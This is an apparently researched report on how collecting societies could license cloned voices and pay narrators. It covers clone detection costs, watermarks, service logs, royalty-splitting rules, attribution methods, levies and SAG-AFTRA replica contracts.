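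These rates won't carry over exactly to other societies. The test included only 65 outsiders, which makes the rates less certain. They were also voice actors, so ordinary speakers might produce fewer false matches against a database of narrators. But false matches increase with the size of the database, and a society might have 10,000 members instead of 1,100. Kato notes that no court or platform uses this exact procedure today. A company with more data could build a better system, but it would have to be much better before a society could send bills without checking them.

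### What a false match costs

Suppose monitoring software examines 10,000 cloned recordings, of which 1,000 copy a society's members and 9,000 copy other people. This mix is an assumption, since nobody knows the real one. The generic encoder recognizes 68 percent of the members' clones, so it finds at most 680. It also wrongly attributes about half of the other 9,000 to members. That adds about 4,500 false matches, so only about 13 percent of its matches are correct.

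A person therefore has to review each flag. Suppose a review takes five minutes and the reviewer earns $24 an hour, so each one costs $2. The society spends $10,360 on 5,180 flags to confirm 680 clones, or about $15 for each true match:

| | Generic encoder | Specialized encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Members' clones found | 680 | 820 |
| False accusations | 4,500 | 1,400 |
| Share of flags that are right | 13 percent | 37 percent |
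| Review cost per true match | $15.24 | $5.41 |

The table slightly overstates the generic encoder's performance because it leaves out about 190 clones of members that the software would attribute to the wrong member.

The share of clones that copy members matters as much as the software. If half of the 10,000 clones copied members, 58 percent of the generic encoder's flags would be correct, and each true match would cost about $3.50. If only 1 percent did, 1.4 percent of the flags would be correct, and each true match would cost nearly $150. A society should therefore search where its members' clones are likely to be, which for narrators might mean audiobook stores and advertisements rather than the whole internet.

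The example also assumes that somebody has already separated cloned speech from real speech. Without that step, the software would flag people's real voices about as often as clones of them. Kato recommends running a detector for synthetic speech first, but such detectors are less accurate on speech from unfamiliar cloning systems. YouTube users upload more than 500 hours of video a minute, or 720,000 hours a day. If the whole process made one false flag per 100 hours, reviewing those flags at $2 each would cost $14,400 a day, or about $5.3 million a year.

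Reviewers make mistakes too. Kato cites a study by Hayashi and colleagues in which 798 regular viewers of an online performer judged pairs of acting voices. When a pair included that performer's voice and a different person's, 56 percent of viewers thought they were hearing one speaker. The study used few voices, so it's weak evidence, but a reviewer who only listens for five minutes probably won't settle many hard cases. Checking how the maker labeled the voice, or asking the company where it came from, would work better but take longer.

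### What existing societies deduct

Songwriters' societies pay for monitoring, licensing, legal work and everything else out of the money they collect. ASCAP does all this on about 10 percent of its revenue. BMI keeps 15 percent, which also has to provide a profit for its owners.

A society for voices would struggle to keep its deduction that low if it had to search for clones. If it deducted 10 percent and spent all of it on reviewing flags, at $15 a match, each clone it found would have to bring in about $150. A 15 percent deduction would lower that to about $100. With the specialized encoder and a 10 percent deduction, it would be about $54. These figures leave out software, staff to negotiate the license, and the cost of users who refuse to pay.

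The fee for a $5 video clip can't cover that search, but 10 percent of the fee for a $3,000 audiobook, or $300, would pay for reviewing enough flags to find about 20 clones. If a society divides its monitoring costs equally among members, narrators who make cheap clips will pay to protect those who make audiobooks. Deducting the cost from recovered fees would be fairer, but then nobody would search for the cheap clips.

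The society should follow ASCAP's rule for songs and count carefully where the money is, accepting rough estimates or no count elsewhere. It also has an advantage over societies that license bars, because a cloning service's software can record every clip it makes, while a bar has no automatic record of what its band plays.

### Logs from cloning services

When a customer asks a service to read a script in a licensed voice, the software already has a record of which voice it is using and the length of the audio. It can add the customer's account number and the type of use, such as an audiobook or an advertisement. At the end of the month, the service sends the society the totals, so nobody has to identify the speaker from the audio. The service can keep the scripts unless the society needs to check one against a narrator's exclusions.

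Societies already license companies that report their own use. BMI's *Commercial Music Services* describes how BMI pays songwriters for the background music that companies supply to shops and other businesses. BMI combines each service's fees with its performance data, so the money goes to the songwriters whose music that service played. When a small service fails to send usable data, BMI substitutes other data. A society for voices should be reluctant to do this, because the popular narrators on one app may be very different from those on another. It could instead make a usable log a condition of the license.

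A service that pays by the clip has a reason to leave clips out of its log, so the society has to check. It could pose as an ordinary customer, buy clips, and see whether they appear in the log. If a service left out a random 5 percent of its clips, 60 test purchases would catch it about 95 percent of the time. At $5 a clip, the test would cost $300. A service that hid only certain customers' clips could pass this test, so the license should also let the society's accountants compare the log with the service's sales.

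A generation log doesn't record how many people heard a clip, and a narrator may reasonably want more money for one with ten million views than for one with ten. The society could charge a flat fee per clip or set a higher price in advance for national advertising. It could also count views with audio fingerprints, but it would need a platform's help. YouTube limits Content ID, its fingerprinting system, to owners with exclusive rights to a large body of material. The society may not qualify, because the recordings made with a licensed clone may belong to the customers.

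Logs are also of little help in tracking how voices are used in training. They can show that a customer chose Anna's voice, but not how much each of the millions of people in the training data contributed to the result.

### Watermarks

A synthetic recording can lose its file name and end up in somebody else's video. An audio watermark is a signal that people can't easily hear but software can detect. In principle, a voice-cloning service could add one to every clip, and a platform could read it to learn that the clip is synthetic, or even whose voice it uses.

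The watermark has to survive any later changes to the recording. *SoK* (2025) surveyed 22 watermarking methods and tested nine with open-source code. None withstood every distortion in the tests. Newer work has confirmed that neural codecs have replaced ordinary compression as the main problem. These AI systems compress speech into a short series of codes, then generate the sound again from those codes. The rebuilt speech sounds almost the same, but the watermark may be gone.

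Juvela (2026), in *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking*, tested two leading watermarks, AudioSeal and WavMark. Detectors set to raise a false alarm on 1 percent of unmarked clips found each watermark in every marked clip after MP3 compression at ordinary quality. After compression with any of four neural codecs, they found each watermark in at most 2.2 percent of marked clips, little better than the false-alarm rate. Both watermarks survived a fifth codec almost perfectly.

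Juvela also trained a new watermark to withstand two of the neural codecs. It survived one codec it had not been trained on in 77 percent of clips and another in 63 percent. When the clips went through three randomly chosen codecs in a row, the detector found the watermark in only 22 percent of them. This is a real improvement, but anyone who wants to remove the watermark can run the clip through more codecs, many of which are free to download.

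Other recent methods look stronger. *CRAW* (Chernin and Fetaya, 2026) measures detection by F1 score, which combines the share of watermarks found with the share of detections that are correct, and has a maximum of 1. After the audio passed through neural codecs, five existing methods scored at most 0.252. CRAW's own method scored at least 0.826 on every distortion in the main comparison, including codecs that weren't used in its training. *DuraMark* (2026) adds its watermark while the system generates the speech, and its detection rate stayed above 95 percent in tests that included four neural codecs. That approach suits a society because its customers generate the speech themselves and could add the watermark then.

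Using a watermark to pay the right person is harder. CRAW's standard watermark carries 10 bits, enough for 1,024 messages. A society with 10,000 narrators would need at least 14 bits to give each a number, and more to identify the customer as well. The F1 scores measure whether the detector noticed a watermark, not whether it read the whole message correctly. If one wrong bit turned Anna's number into Ben's, Ben would get her money. The society could instead use the watermark only to recognize a licensed clip, then look up the narrator in the service's log.

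A watermark helps only if the person making the clone wants to use it or can't avoid it. An advertiser with a license has no reason to remove the proof that it paid. Someone running an open model at home can turn the watermark off or use a model that never had one. A missing watermark therefore doesn't show that a recording is real or that it broke anyone's rules.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio to mark it in a form that software can read. With some exceptions, people who use AI to make deepfakes must also disclose that the content is artificial. Juvela calls the act the most prominent law behind the growing demand for watermarks. These duties would help a collecting society tell synthetic speech from real speech and avoid many false matches. But the mark only has to show that the audio is synthetic, so the society would still have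 to find out whose voice it imitates and whether that person agreed.

### YouTube's likeness detection

A society could avoid much of the cost of monitoring if platforms did it themselves. YouTube has been building a tool to do this, called likeness detection, which began with faces. According to a YouTube help page online in April 2026, a user over 18 enrolls with a government ID and a short video of their face. The software then scans new uploads and shows the user possible matches. The user can either ask YouTube to remove a video or take no action.

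The user reviews the matches, so YouTube doesn't act automatically on false ones. But the user isn't paid for this work, and some of the matches are real clips of the user. YouTube also doesn't grant every removal request. It considers, for example, whether a video is parody or satire.

In September 2026, YouTube added voice matching to its existing likeness detection tool to make it more accurate, as Macdonald (2026) reported in *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections*. On December 4, YouTube began rolling out a separate tool that searches for AI imitations of singers' voices. According to Diab (2026), in *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*, the tool scans YouTube automatically on behalf of participating artists, and they or their representatives decide whether to request removal. A collecting society might be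 able to represent singers who have no manager.

It's too early to know how well the singing tool works. YouTube's earlier face tool had led to a "very small" number of removals, according to eWeek's *YouTube Expands AI Likeness Detection to Celebrities*. That could mean there were few harmful videos, the software missed them, or people chose to leave them up. Anyone judging the new tool would need to know how often it misses clones and how often it flags innocent singers, the two rates Kato measured for voice actors.

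The tool also can't yet collect money. Flynn (2026) points out in *YouTube cracks down on AI-generated music* that Content ID lets an owner leave a video up and take its advertising revenue, but artists can't do that with the clones the new tool finds. Diab, who runs YouTube's business dealings with record companies, told Flynn that control comes first and "may lead to future opportunities". If YouTube adds payments, a singer could earn from fans' clones there without joining a society, but would have to accept whatever share YouTube offered unless a society or a label bargained for more.

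The tool is less useful to narrators because it detects singing and searches only YouTube. A narrator whose cloned voice reads audiobooks in another company's app would need that company to run a similar scan, or a society to pay for one.

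## Setting rates and dividing royalty pools

A society that knows how often customers used each member's voice still has to decide how much to charge them and how to divide the money. Most societies use some version of two formulas:

pool = licensee's revenue × rate − costs

member's payment = pool × (member's weighted use ÷ all members' weighted use)

GVL, a German society for performers and record labels, follows the first formula in its *Distribution Plans from 2021 onwards* (2024). It must pay out everything it collects, minus its necessary administration costs.

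### Dividing $900,000

Suppose a voice-cloning app earns $10 million a year and pays 10 percent of it to a society of 5,000 narrators. The society receives $1 million, keeps 10 percent for its costs and has $900,000 left. That deduction is realistic, since GEMA, the German songwriters' society, deducted 10 percent from online royalties before a reduction planned for January 2026, according to its *Significantly higher royalties for music creators*.

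If 50 popular narrators account for 60 percent of the use, they share $540,000 and get $10,800 each. The other 4,950 share $360,000 and get about $73 each. Other rules would divide the same pool very differently:

| Rule | Each of the 50 popular narrators | Each of the other 4,950 |
|---|---|---|
| By use | $10,800 | $73 |
| By use, with a $100 minimum | $8,100 | $100 |
| Half by use, half equally | $5,490 | $126 |
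| Equal shares | $180 | $180 |

The table assumes that customers use the less popular voices equally. In practice, dividing the pool by use would give some of those narrators several hundred dollars and many of them nothing.

Equal shares favor the 4,950 less popular members but probably wouldn't last, because a popular narrator who brings in $10,800 and receives $180 would do better to leave and license her voice directly. If all 50 popular narrators left, they would take 60 percent of the use with them. A $100 minimum would cost each of them a quarter of her royalties, which she might accept if the society saves her enough work.

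A minimum payment also attracts people who join only to collect it. If another 5,000 people joined and no customer ever chose their voices, paying every member $100 would cost $1 million, more than the whole pool. The society could limit the minimum to members whose voices customers had used at least once, but a member could easily qualify by buying one clip of their own voice.

Weights let a society pay for very different uses from the same pool. Suppose Anna's clone reads 600 minutes of product videos, with a weight of 1, and Ben's reads 100 minutes of national advertising, with a weight of 10. Multiplying minutes by weight gives Anna 600 units and Ben 1,000. If the pool is $900,000 and all the members together have a million units, each unit is worth 90 cents, so Anna gets $540 and Ben gets $900. Counting only minutes would have given Anna six times as much as Ben. Someone has to choose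 the weight for advertising, and no measurement can settle whether it should be 5, 10 or 20.

### What the rate should be

The rate affects how much everyone in the pool receives. At the 2.2 percent of revenue that BMI charges radio stations, the popular narrators would get $2,376 each and the others $16. At the 30 percent that GEMA wants from music generators, those payments would be $32,400 and $218.

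A voice app can offer invented voices that belong to nobody, whereas a radio station has no good substitute for the songs its listeners want to hear. The app will therefore pay no more for real people's voices than the revenue they add. If licensed voices add $2 million of the app's $10 million in revenue, a $1 million fee would take half of what they add, and a $3 million fee would make the app drop them.

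The society also has to decide which revenue its rate applies to. ElevenLabs (2026) reports that it has launched 10 million conversational agents for work such as sales and support, and that large organizations now provide 55 percent of its revenue. If the society charged a percentage of all that revenue, it would be charging for agents that don't use any member's voice. Charging only for speech made with members' voices would be fairer, and the society could measure that speech from the service's logs. In music, a federal court can set the rate when ASCAP or BMI can't agree with a customer, but a new society for voices would have to bargain without a court to settle disputes over rates.

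### Lessons from streaming

US law sets how SoundExchange divides the money it collects from internet and satellite radio. Half goes to the owner of the recording, usually a label. The featured performer gets 45 percent, and funds for session musicians and backing singers get the remaining 5 percent. SoundExchange pays the featured performer directly, so a label can't keep that share to recover an advance.

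This is a useful precedent for voices. A narrator whose publisher owns her recordings could still be sure of her share if a law fixed the royalty split and the society paid her directly. A split written only into the society's rules would protect her less, because the publisher could demand her share back in its next contract with her.

Subscription services also choose how to pool the money. *Computational Copyright* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two models. Under the pro-rata model, which Spotify and Apple Music use, a service pools all its subscription revenue and divides it according to each artist's share of total streams. Under the user-centric model, each subscriber's money goes only to the artists that subscriber played.

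Suppose two customers each pay a voice app $100 a month. One makes 10 clips with Anna's voice and the other makes 990 with Ben's. At a 10 percent royalty rate, the pool is $20, ignoring costs. Under the pro-rata model, Anna gets 20 cents and Ben gets $19.80. Under the user-centric model, they get $10 each. Pro rata favors voices that suit heavy users, such as people who mass-produce short videos, while the user-centric model favors a narrator whose customers make one recording a month.

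The choice of model also affects fraud. In September 2024, US prosecutors charged Michael Smith, a North Carolina musician, with using bots to play AI-generated songs billions of times and collecting more than $10 million in royalties. According to the indictment, he once calculated that 1,040 accounts each playing 636 songs a day, at half a cent a play, would earn about $3,300 a day, or $99,000 a month. If subscriptions were $10 a month, the accounts would cost $10,400 a month. Under the user-centric model, the accounts could never earn back more than their own subscriptions, so the scheme would lose money.

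A dishonest narrator could try the same thing by generating clips in his cloned voice all night on a flat-rate plan. He would lose money doing this on a service that charges by the clip, because he would get back only a small part of each payment. A society that licenses flat-rate plans should therefore use the user-centric model or count only the recordings that customers download. It should also look for accounts that use one voice suspiciously often.

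Streaming services have also stopped paying for very small amounts of use. Since 2024, Spotify has paid recording royalties only on tracks with at least 1,000 streams in the previous 12 months. It said tracks below that level earned an average of about three cents a month, and that the money often never reached the artist because distributors set minimum withdrawals. Spotify now adds this money to what qualifying tracks earn.

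The same rule would do little for popular narrators. Suppose 2,000 of the 5,000 members account for 2 percent of the use, worth $9 each. Excluding them would raise a popular narrator's payment from $10,800 to about $11,020. It would also save 2,000 bank transfers, but holding each member's $9 until the balance reached, say, $50 would do the same and seems better, because the member eventually gets the money.

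### Money without an owner

Before 2021, American streaming services often couldn't tell who had written the songs they played, so they held on to the royalties. In February 2021, twenty services handed $424 million of this money to the Mechanical Licensing Collective, which had to use the services' old usage records to find the owners.

The streaming services knew which recordings they had played, but often didn't know which song was on each recording or who owned that song. DiMA, their trade association, told the U.S. Copyright Office that their reports identify every track by its recording code but often contain no publishing information.

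If nobody claims the royalties, the law eventually lets the collective divide them among the song owners it has identified, in proportion to their market share. The money is paid out, but it tends to go from obscure songwriters to large publishers. Publishers who expect to receive unclaimed money also have less reason to look hard for the missing writers.

A society for licensed replicas could mostly avoid this problem by verifying people when they join and giving each voice a number that the cloning service records with every clip. Members might still move or die without telling the society, but it would know whose money it was holding.

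A society that collected for people who had never joined would find it much harder than the streaming services do to identify whom to pay, because a person talking in the background of somebody else's video has no recording code. If it divided the unclaimed money by market share, professional narrators would get paid for the voices of people who had never heard of the society. It would be fairer to stop collecting for people it can't find, or to spend the money on something that benefits them, such as free help with removing clones.

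### Payment by proxy

When societies don't know what a customer played, they often divide that customer's fee using data from other customers. Every PRO that answered the U.S. Copyright Office's question about this said it used such proxy or survey data to some extent.

The National Independent Talent Organization, a trade group for independent agents and managers, told the Office that ASCAP directly tracks only the top 2,500 shows and BMI only the top 300 tours. It said royalties for the rest come from pools based on aggregate data and the setlists artists submit. In its own comments, BMI described a database of the 300 highest-earning tours and festivals each quarter.

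BMI argues that tracking every live performance would cost more than the extra royalties it would produce. The National Music Publishers' Association adds that songwriters and publishers pay for the tracking, so they should decide how much to buy. These are good arguments for using proxies in small bars, but the errors they introduce affect some people more than others.

The National Independent Venue Association says proxies favor the most commercially successful songwriters because their songs appear in the data. The RITE Royalties Coalition cited surveys by Sound Music Cities in which an estimated 45 to 60 percent of local music creators belonged to no PRO. Both groups oppose the PROs on fees, and non-members aren't owed a share of the pool. But local songwriters who do belong can also lose out if their songs don't appear in the data.

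Members can correct some of this themselves. SESAC receives more than 17,000 setlists a year through its website, and Richard Paul, an independent songwriter with no big hits, told the Office that he got paid after submitting his. But the talent organization had heard that many artists find the process too cumbersome for the money.

Suppose a small voice app pays in $10,000 but provides no usage log, so the society divides the money using the large app's data. Even if every clip on the small app used one little-known narrator's voice, she would get only about 73 cents. She also can't send in a setlist, because she doesn't know what her cloned voice has been used to read.

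### When nobody's voice is played

Counting clips doesn't help divide royalties among people whose recordings trained a general speech model, because each of them contributed a little to everything the model generates.

The simplest method, dividing the $900,000 pool equally among 50 million speakers, would give each 1.8 cents, less than the cost of sending it. Dividing the pool by hours of speech would pay 18 cents for each of the 5 million hours, so a person with ten hours in the training set would earn $1.80. Paying each speaker even $10 would cost $500 million.

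With 10,000 professional narrators, the same pool would pay $90 each. That is little compensation for helping to build a competitor, but enough to be worth sending. Payment for training therefore seems practical for a defined group of professionals, but not for everyone whose voice is online unless the fees are very large.

Equal payment also does not reflect the quality of the recordings. Ten hours of clear speech in a rare dialect might improve a model far more than ten hours of another English podcast. Several music organizations hope to measure such contributions by tracing each output back to the training data that influenced it.

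### STIM's license

STIM, the Swedish songwriters' society, launched a license for AI music companies in September 2025. The first customer was Songfox, a Stockholm start-up whose users make covers and AI-generated songs. Desmarais (2025) reported that STIM had signed the deal on behalf of its 100,000 members, but the pilot is much smaller. It covers only right holders the society has specifically consulted, according to STIM's *What should I do if I want my music to be included*.

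The license charges for training, for access to the service and for later use of the music it generates. STIM argues that training data creates value at all three stages, so a single payment for copying wouldn't be enough. *Generating Music, Paying Musicians* explains that the training fee depends partly on the number of works and the size of the developer's business. Right holders also get a share of later revenue, though the percentages aren't public.

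STIM splits the training fee equally among all the works in the license and divides the money from generated music according to how much each work influenced the output. If the influence scores aren't reliable, it divides that money according to how the service used the works in its training data.

An equal payment per work is easy to check, but it rewards people for registering more works. In the United States, BMI told the U.S. Copyright Office that a rival, Pro Music Rights, claimed 7.4 percent of the market based on about 2 million works, including music reportedly generated by its own AI program. BMI is not a neutral source on a competitor, but the incentive to inflate a catalog is real. A society for voices should pay per verified person or per hour of real speech, since a narrator could otherwise collect more by splitting one audiobook into a thousand files.

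The influence scores come from a company called Sureel. Its software must be part of the model's training, when it learns a set of numbers for each work. It later uses those numbers to estimate the work's percentage influence on a new song. The license therefore doesn't help collect payment from Suno and Udio for models they trained without Sureel. A developer that retrains its model also needs a new license, according to STIM's *License for AI services*.

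Songfox's users can't tell by listening which works influenced a song, so everyone has to trust the attribution scores. CISAC's *STIM launches world’s first collective AI music licence* described the technology as "neutral, third-party" attribution. In June 2026, Warner Music bought Sureel. According to ArtistDirect's *Warner Music Group Acquires AI Attribution Startup Sureel AI* (2026), Sureel will keep operating as an independent platform, and it also monitors voice clones. Even so, Warner owns a large share of the world's recordings and now also owns the company that scores their influence. A society for voices that used Sureel would want an outside auditor to test the scores.

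Little evidence exists yet of what the license pays. *Generating Music, Paying Musicians* found no concrete examples of payments because the license was too new. STIM calls attribution "relatively new and untested" and requires its customers to provide monthly analyses, partly to learn whether attribution works.

Similar projects are also at an early stage. In Canada, SOCAN and Musical AI will start with tracking and pay creators later, according to Hypebot's *SOCAN and Musical AI to Track (and Eventually Pay) Creators* (2026). A November 2026 deal between the AI company Sonilo and the distributor Symphonic promises artists compensation for training, but Hypebot's *AI Companies Want Independent Music. This Time, They're Asking Permission* (2026) notes that questions remain about the royalties.

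### GEMA's 30 percent

GEMA introduced its own license in September 2024, a year before STIM did. GEMA's *Two components* sets the first component at 30 percent of a provider's net income from generative AI, including subscriptions. The license applies to any provider that serves the German market, wherever it trained its model.

A provider with little or no income still owes a minimum royalty, which rises with the amount of music its users generate. Such a minimum would be important for voices because many cloning services give away free clips to attract customers. If a free app with no income generated 20 million minutes of speech and the minimum was one cent a minute, it would owe $200,000, even though a 30 percent share of its income would be zero.

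GEMA's second component covers later uses of the music, such as when a shop plays it or a streaming service offers it. GEMA wants right holders to get at least as much as they would for music written entirely by people.

Some streaming services are moving the other way. *By Refusing to Pay Royalties to AI Music* (Boisvert, 2026) reports that Tidal adopted a policy in June 2026 of not paying royalties on AI music. This protects human musicians from sharing a pro-rata pool with millions of generated songs, but it also leaves no royalties from those songs for the people whose work trained the generators. STIM tries to avoid this conflict by requiring its customers to ensure that generated music doesn't reduce the pool for ordinary music. A voice society could similarly keep separate pools for audiobooks read by clones and those read by people.

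So far GEMA has done better in court than in selling licenses. Its March 2026 report listed its court victory over OpenAI as a "high opportunity" for additional income, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Germany’s GEMA paid out $1.3B to rightsholders in 2025, up 1.4% YoY*. That suggests most of the money has yet to arrive. In July, a Munich court ruled largely in GEMA's favor against Suno over six songs, including "Mambo No. 5". Suno must disclose its related profits, but the amount of any damages is undecided and the ruling isn't final, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026).

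### Generative Content ID

Deng and colleagues have published the details of their attribution method, Generative Content ID, so it is easier to judge than Sureel's. They named it after YouTube's Content ID system.

They define a training piece's influence by asking what would happen if the developer removed that piece and trained the model again:

influence = score with the piece − score without it

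The score is the logarithm of the probability that the model would generate a given new song. If removing a piece from the training data makes the song less likely, the piece helped to produce it. With this score, a piece's influence on a passage is the sum of its influences on the notes, so a society could calculate payments for just the 20 seconds that an advertiser used.

Retraining a large model once for every piece of music would take too much computation. Deng and colleagues instead use the trained model to estimate each piece's influence on a new song. They calculate how giving the piece slightly more weight in training would have changed the model, and therefore the song.

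To test the estimates, the researchers retrained models without randomly chosen groups of pieces and compared the actual changes with the predicted ones. They trained one model on 5,000 piano excerpts and the other on 28,000 excerpts of pop melodies and harmonies. The better of two estimation methods produced rankings that correlated with the retraining results at 0.354 for piano and 0.410 for pop, where 1 would mean a perfect ranking and random scores gave a correlation near 0.

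Deng and colleagues consider this correlation of 0.41 reasonably high. It is clearly much better than guessing, but payments based on it would rank many people in the wrong order. The test also compared whole groups of pieces, so it is weaker evidence of whether any one songwriter would get the right amount. Both models worked with written musical notes rather than sound, so the method may not be as accurate for speech.

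Paying only the people whose work the output resembles would miss some whose work influenced it. Three software measures of musical similarity had correlations of only 0.014 to 0.068 with the results of retraining. They picked out the few most influential pieces but missed others that sounded quite different from the new song. Removing those other pieces from training made the model noticeably less likely to generate the song. Human listeners' judgments of similarity followed much the same pattern as the software's.

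Deng and colleagues also simulated payments for 500 generated songs. When all the money for each song went to its most influential training piece, the top 1 percent of pieces got 59.6 percent of the money. When the 500 most influential pieces shared it equally, the top 1 percent got 2.6 percent. Weighting those 500 by rank raised the figure to 10.8 percent. The attribution scores were the same each time, so whoever chooses the payment rule has a lot of influence over how the money is divided.

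Venable (2026) argues that attribution only has to be good enough for its purpose, since music markets already rely on samples and proxies. The comparison is fair, but errors in a random sample of radio airtime tend to even out over the years. An attribution method might consistently undervalue the same people, such as speakers of a particular dialect, and they would have no playlist to check it against.

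A bigger problem is that Qwen3-TTS can clone a narrator whose recordings were never in its training data. Her influence score would be zero, even though the customer chose the clip because it sounds like her. Attribution can at best help divide a fee for training. The fee for a replica should go to the person the customer asked for, and the service's log already records who that was.

### Flat levies

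Some countries have avoided tracking altogether by charging a levy on blank media. Gervais and Finlay (2026) explain in *Collective Management* that a company that sells blank CDs, or phones with storage, benefits when its customers copy music onto them, and that no right holder could monitor what each customer copies at home. The manufacturer or seller pays a fixed amount, which goes to composers, publishers and record labels.

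A levy on voice-cloning software could likewise reach people who run it at home, if they bought something the levy covered. But Alibaba gives Qwen3-TTS away, so a levy set as a percentage of its price would raise nothing. A levy on powerful graphics cards would reach those users, but people who bought the cards to play games would pay it too.

Levies can also become outdated quickly. A 1992 US law put one on digital audio recorders and blank digital media, but not on ordinary computers. In 1999, a federal appeals court held that the law didn't cover an early portable MP3 player. People then did most of their copying on devices exempt from the levy.

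The main objection to a levy is that it can't distinguish between uses. A student who clones her own voice pays the same as one who clones a singer, and the singer can't prevent the cloning by refusing the levy money. Without usage data, the society also has to divide the money using proxy measures, which probably favor people who are already famous.

Germany's government has proposed something in between. In its response to an EU consultation, it called for generative AI providers to pay when their systems produce content that competes with human work. Schwarzkopp (2026) reports in *Bundesregierung will Suno & Co für generierte Musik zur Kasse bitten* that the money would go through collecting societies. Only right holders who let developers train on their works for free would get a share. Those who refuse could still negotiate their own licenses.

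Unlike an ordinary levy, this keeps a right to refuse. A star with a good lawyer has a real choice, but a little-known narrator who refused would probably get no license and no levy money, and the generated speech would still compete with her. Schwarzkopp also reports the government's warning that new rules could make AI models more expensive or less available.

### Voice marketplaces

A narrator can also avoid pools by offering her voice through a company's marketplace. ElevenLabs describes its marketplace as the industry's first where creators can earn money from their "voice IP". When a customer picks a voice, the company knows whose it is and can pay that person for the amount of speech generated, without having to weight the payment by other people's use or estimate the voice's influence.

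Payments from a marketplace can still be small. If a marketplace pays three cents for every 1,000 characters of text, which take about a minute to read aloud, a narrator would earn about $16 for a ten-hour audiobook of around 540,000 characters. She would need more than 180 such books to match a single $3,000 fee she negotiated herself. But if her clone reads thousands of short videos for customers who would never have hired her, she earns those payments without losing any fees.

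A marketplace also protects consent better than a pool does, because a narrator who dislikes the terms can stay out. But she has little bargaining power. The company sets the rate, keeps the records and can promote whichever voices cost it least, and losing one narrator barely affects its catalog.

A collecting society could negotiate the marketplace's rate on behalf of thousands of narrators and audit the marketplace's logs, while the marketplace kept paying each narrator for the use of her own voice. The narrators would get much of the benefit of collective bargaining without sharing a royalty pool.

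## Unions and player associations that already license replicas

Actors' unions already set minimum fees for digital replicas, and athletes' associations sell video game makers the right to depict hundreds of players at once. These organizations are the closest existing models for a collecting society for voices. They have bargaining power that such a society might lack, because studios need living actors and football video games need football players.

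### Replicas in commercials

SAG-AFTRA (2025) puts its membership at about 160,000 actors, announcers, singers and other performers. Its Commercials Contracts took effect in April 2025 and bind the advertisers and agencies that sign them. These contracts have some of the most detailed rules on voice clones.

According to SAG-AFTRA's (2025) summary for members, a producer needs a performer's written consent to make a replica and should normally ask at least 48 hours ahead. If the producer first asks at the recording session, the performer can refuse in good faith. The producer may send her home but must still pay her for the day. Without this rule, an actor already in the studio would find it hard to say no.

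The producer must also give her a "reasonably specific description" of how it will use the replica, the same phrase as in the NO FAKES Act. Any use beyond that description needs new consent. She can agree in advance to future commercials, but only for the same advertiser and product line, so consent for a brand of cereal doesn't cover the same company's pet food. Production of those commercials must also start within the original commercial's two-year maximum period of use.

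When the right to keep the replica runs out, the producer must delete every copy and certify the deletion in writing within 90 days. If a performer has died and nobody can identify or find her representative, the union can give or refuse consent to a replica.

For each commercial that contains a performance by the replica, the producer pays at least 1.5 session fees, unless the performer's session pay already covered that performance. The producer also pays the usual fees for running the commercial. Suppose a voice actor's session fee is $600 and her replica reads a commercial that runs on streaming platforms for a year. She gets $900 for the performance and $7,500 for the year's use, for a total of $8,400, ignoring any holding fees. Pension and health contributions at the full rate of 23.5 percent cost the producer another $1,974.

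At three cents per 1,000 characters, a voice marketplace would pay a performer 1.5 cents for a 30-second script of about 500 characters. The union contract pays far more, mostly because its rates depend on where and how long the commercial runs instead of on the amount of speech. A collecting society could set its rates the same way, but the price difference now gives advertisers that haven't signed the contract a strong reason not to sign.

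The contract bars advertisers that have signed it from using an invented voice that belongs to nobody mainly to save money. If they do, they owe the union's benefit plans whatever a human would have earned. An advertiser that creates an invented performer by prompting an AI system with a real performer's name or recording needs that person's consent and must pay at least a session fee.

The union has a similar rule for music. Under the terms in SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. for Sound Recordings* (2025), a label that releases a track with a purely synthetic voice pays streaming royalties into a fund for performers, as though a human had sung it. This small levy on synthetic voices comes from a contract rather than a law, so it applies only to the labels that agreed to it.

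The Commercials Contracts treat AI training differently from replicas. A producer needs the union's consent to train a generative AI system on work done under the contracts. The contract summary mentions no requirement for the performer's consent as well. This is close to mandatory collective management, because a performer who objects to training depends on the union to refuse.

### Games and films

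Video game performers struck for nearly a year before 95 percent of voting SAG-AFTRA members approved a new agreement in July 2025, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *New SAG-AFTRA 2025 Interactive Media Agreement Approved by Members* (2025). Artificial intelligence was the main issue. During the strike, the union signed more than 195 games to interim and independent agreements. Many small developers were therefore willing to accept its terms in return for access to its members.

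Games raise a problem that most commercials don't, because a character with a cloned voice can keep saying new things after the game comes out. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement* explains that the employer must tell the performer whether the replica will generate speech in real time, as a chatbot does, and whether it will involve sensitive content such as racial slurs. For most uses, a company can't get consent for future games when it first hires the performer, so it has to ask again later.

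The company must also report, within 90 days of a game's release, which characters used a replica and how it calculated the performer's pay. A collecting society would want a similar usage log from a cloning service, but monthly instead of once per game.

The agreement is weaker on price. With the performer's consent, a company may build a replica from existing material or by prompting an AI tool with the performer's name. Davis+Gilbert's *SAG-AFTRA's New Video Game Agreement* (2025) notes that the two sides negotiate pay for these replicas freely. A star can negotiate high pay, but a little-known actor may have to accept what the company offers.

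Film and television had the same gap until this year. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) says that studios already needed consent to use a replica they hadn't made themselves, but there was no minimum price. The new agreement sets the minimum at a day performer's rate. It also adds residuals, the payments actors get when a film or show is reused, wherever a live performance would have earned them.

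For productions that start filming from July 2027, it also requires studios to get an actor's consent before using a replica to dub the actor into another language. Studios could previously do this without asking.

The film agreement gives the union much less control over AI training than the Commercials Contracts, in which advertisers gave it a veto. If a studio is paid for licensing performances to an outside company that trains a commercial AI system, the studio only has to notify the union and, on request, meet to discuss the license, including "remuneration, if any".

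Screen Daily (2026) reported that members approved the film agreement with 91.4 percent of the vote on a turnout of 19.3 percent. About 18 percent of members chose terms that apply to everyone until June 2030. Those terms are minimums, and actors still give or refuse consent to their own replicas. A vote like this would be a poor way to make that decision for a particular actor.

### When a producer breaks the terms

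A performer with a union contract doesn't have to sue alone, because the union can file a grievance, a formal complaint under the contract, and take it to an arbitrator if the company won't settle. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. for Interactive*, a guide to its agreement for independent games, says employers must cooperate when the union asks how they have used a replica. Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, the actors who sued Lovo, found out that their voices were being used only when they heard them.

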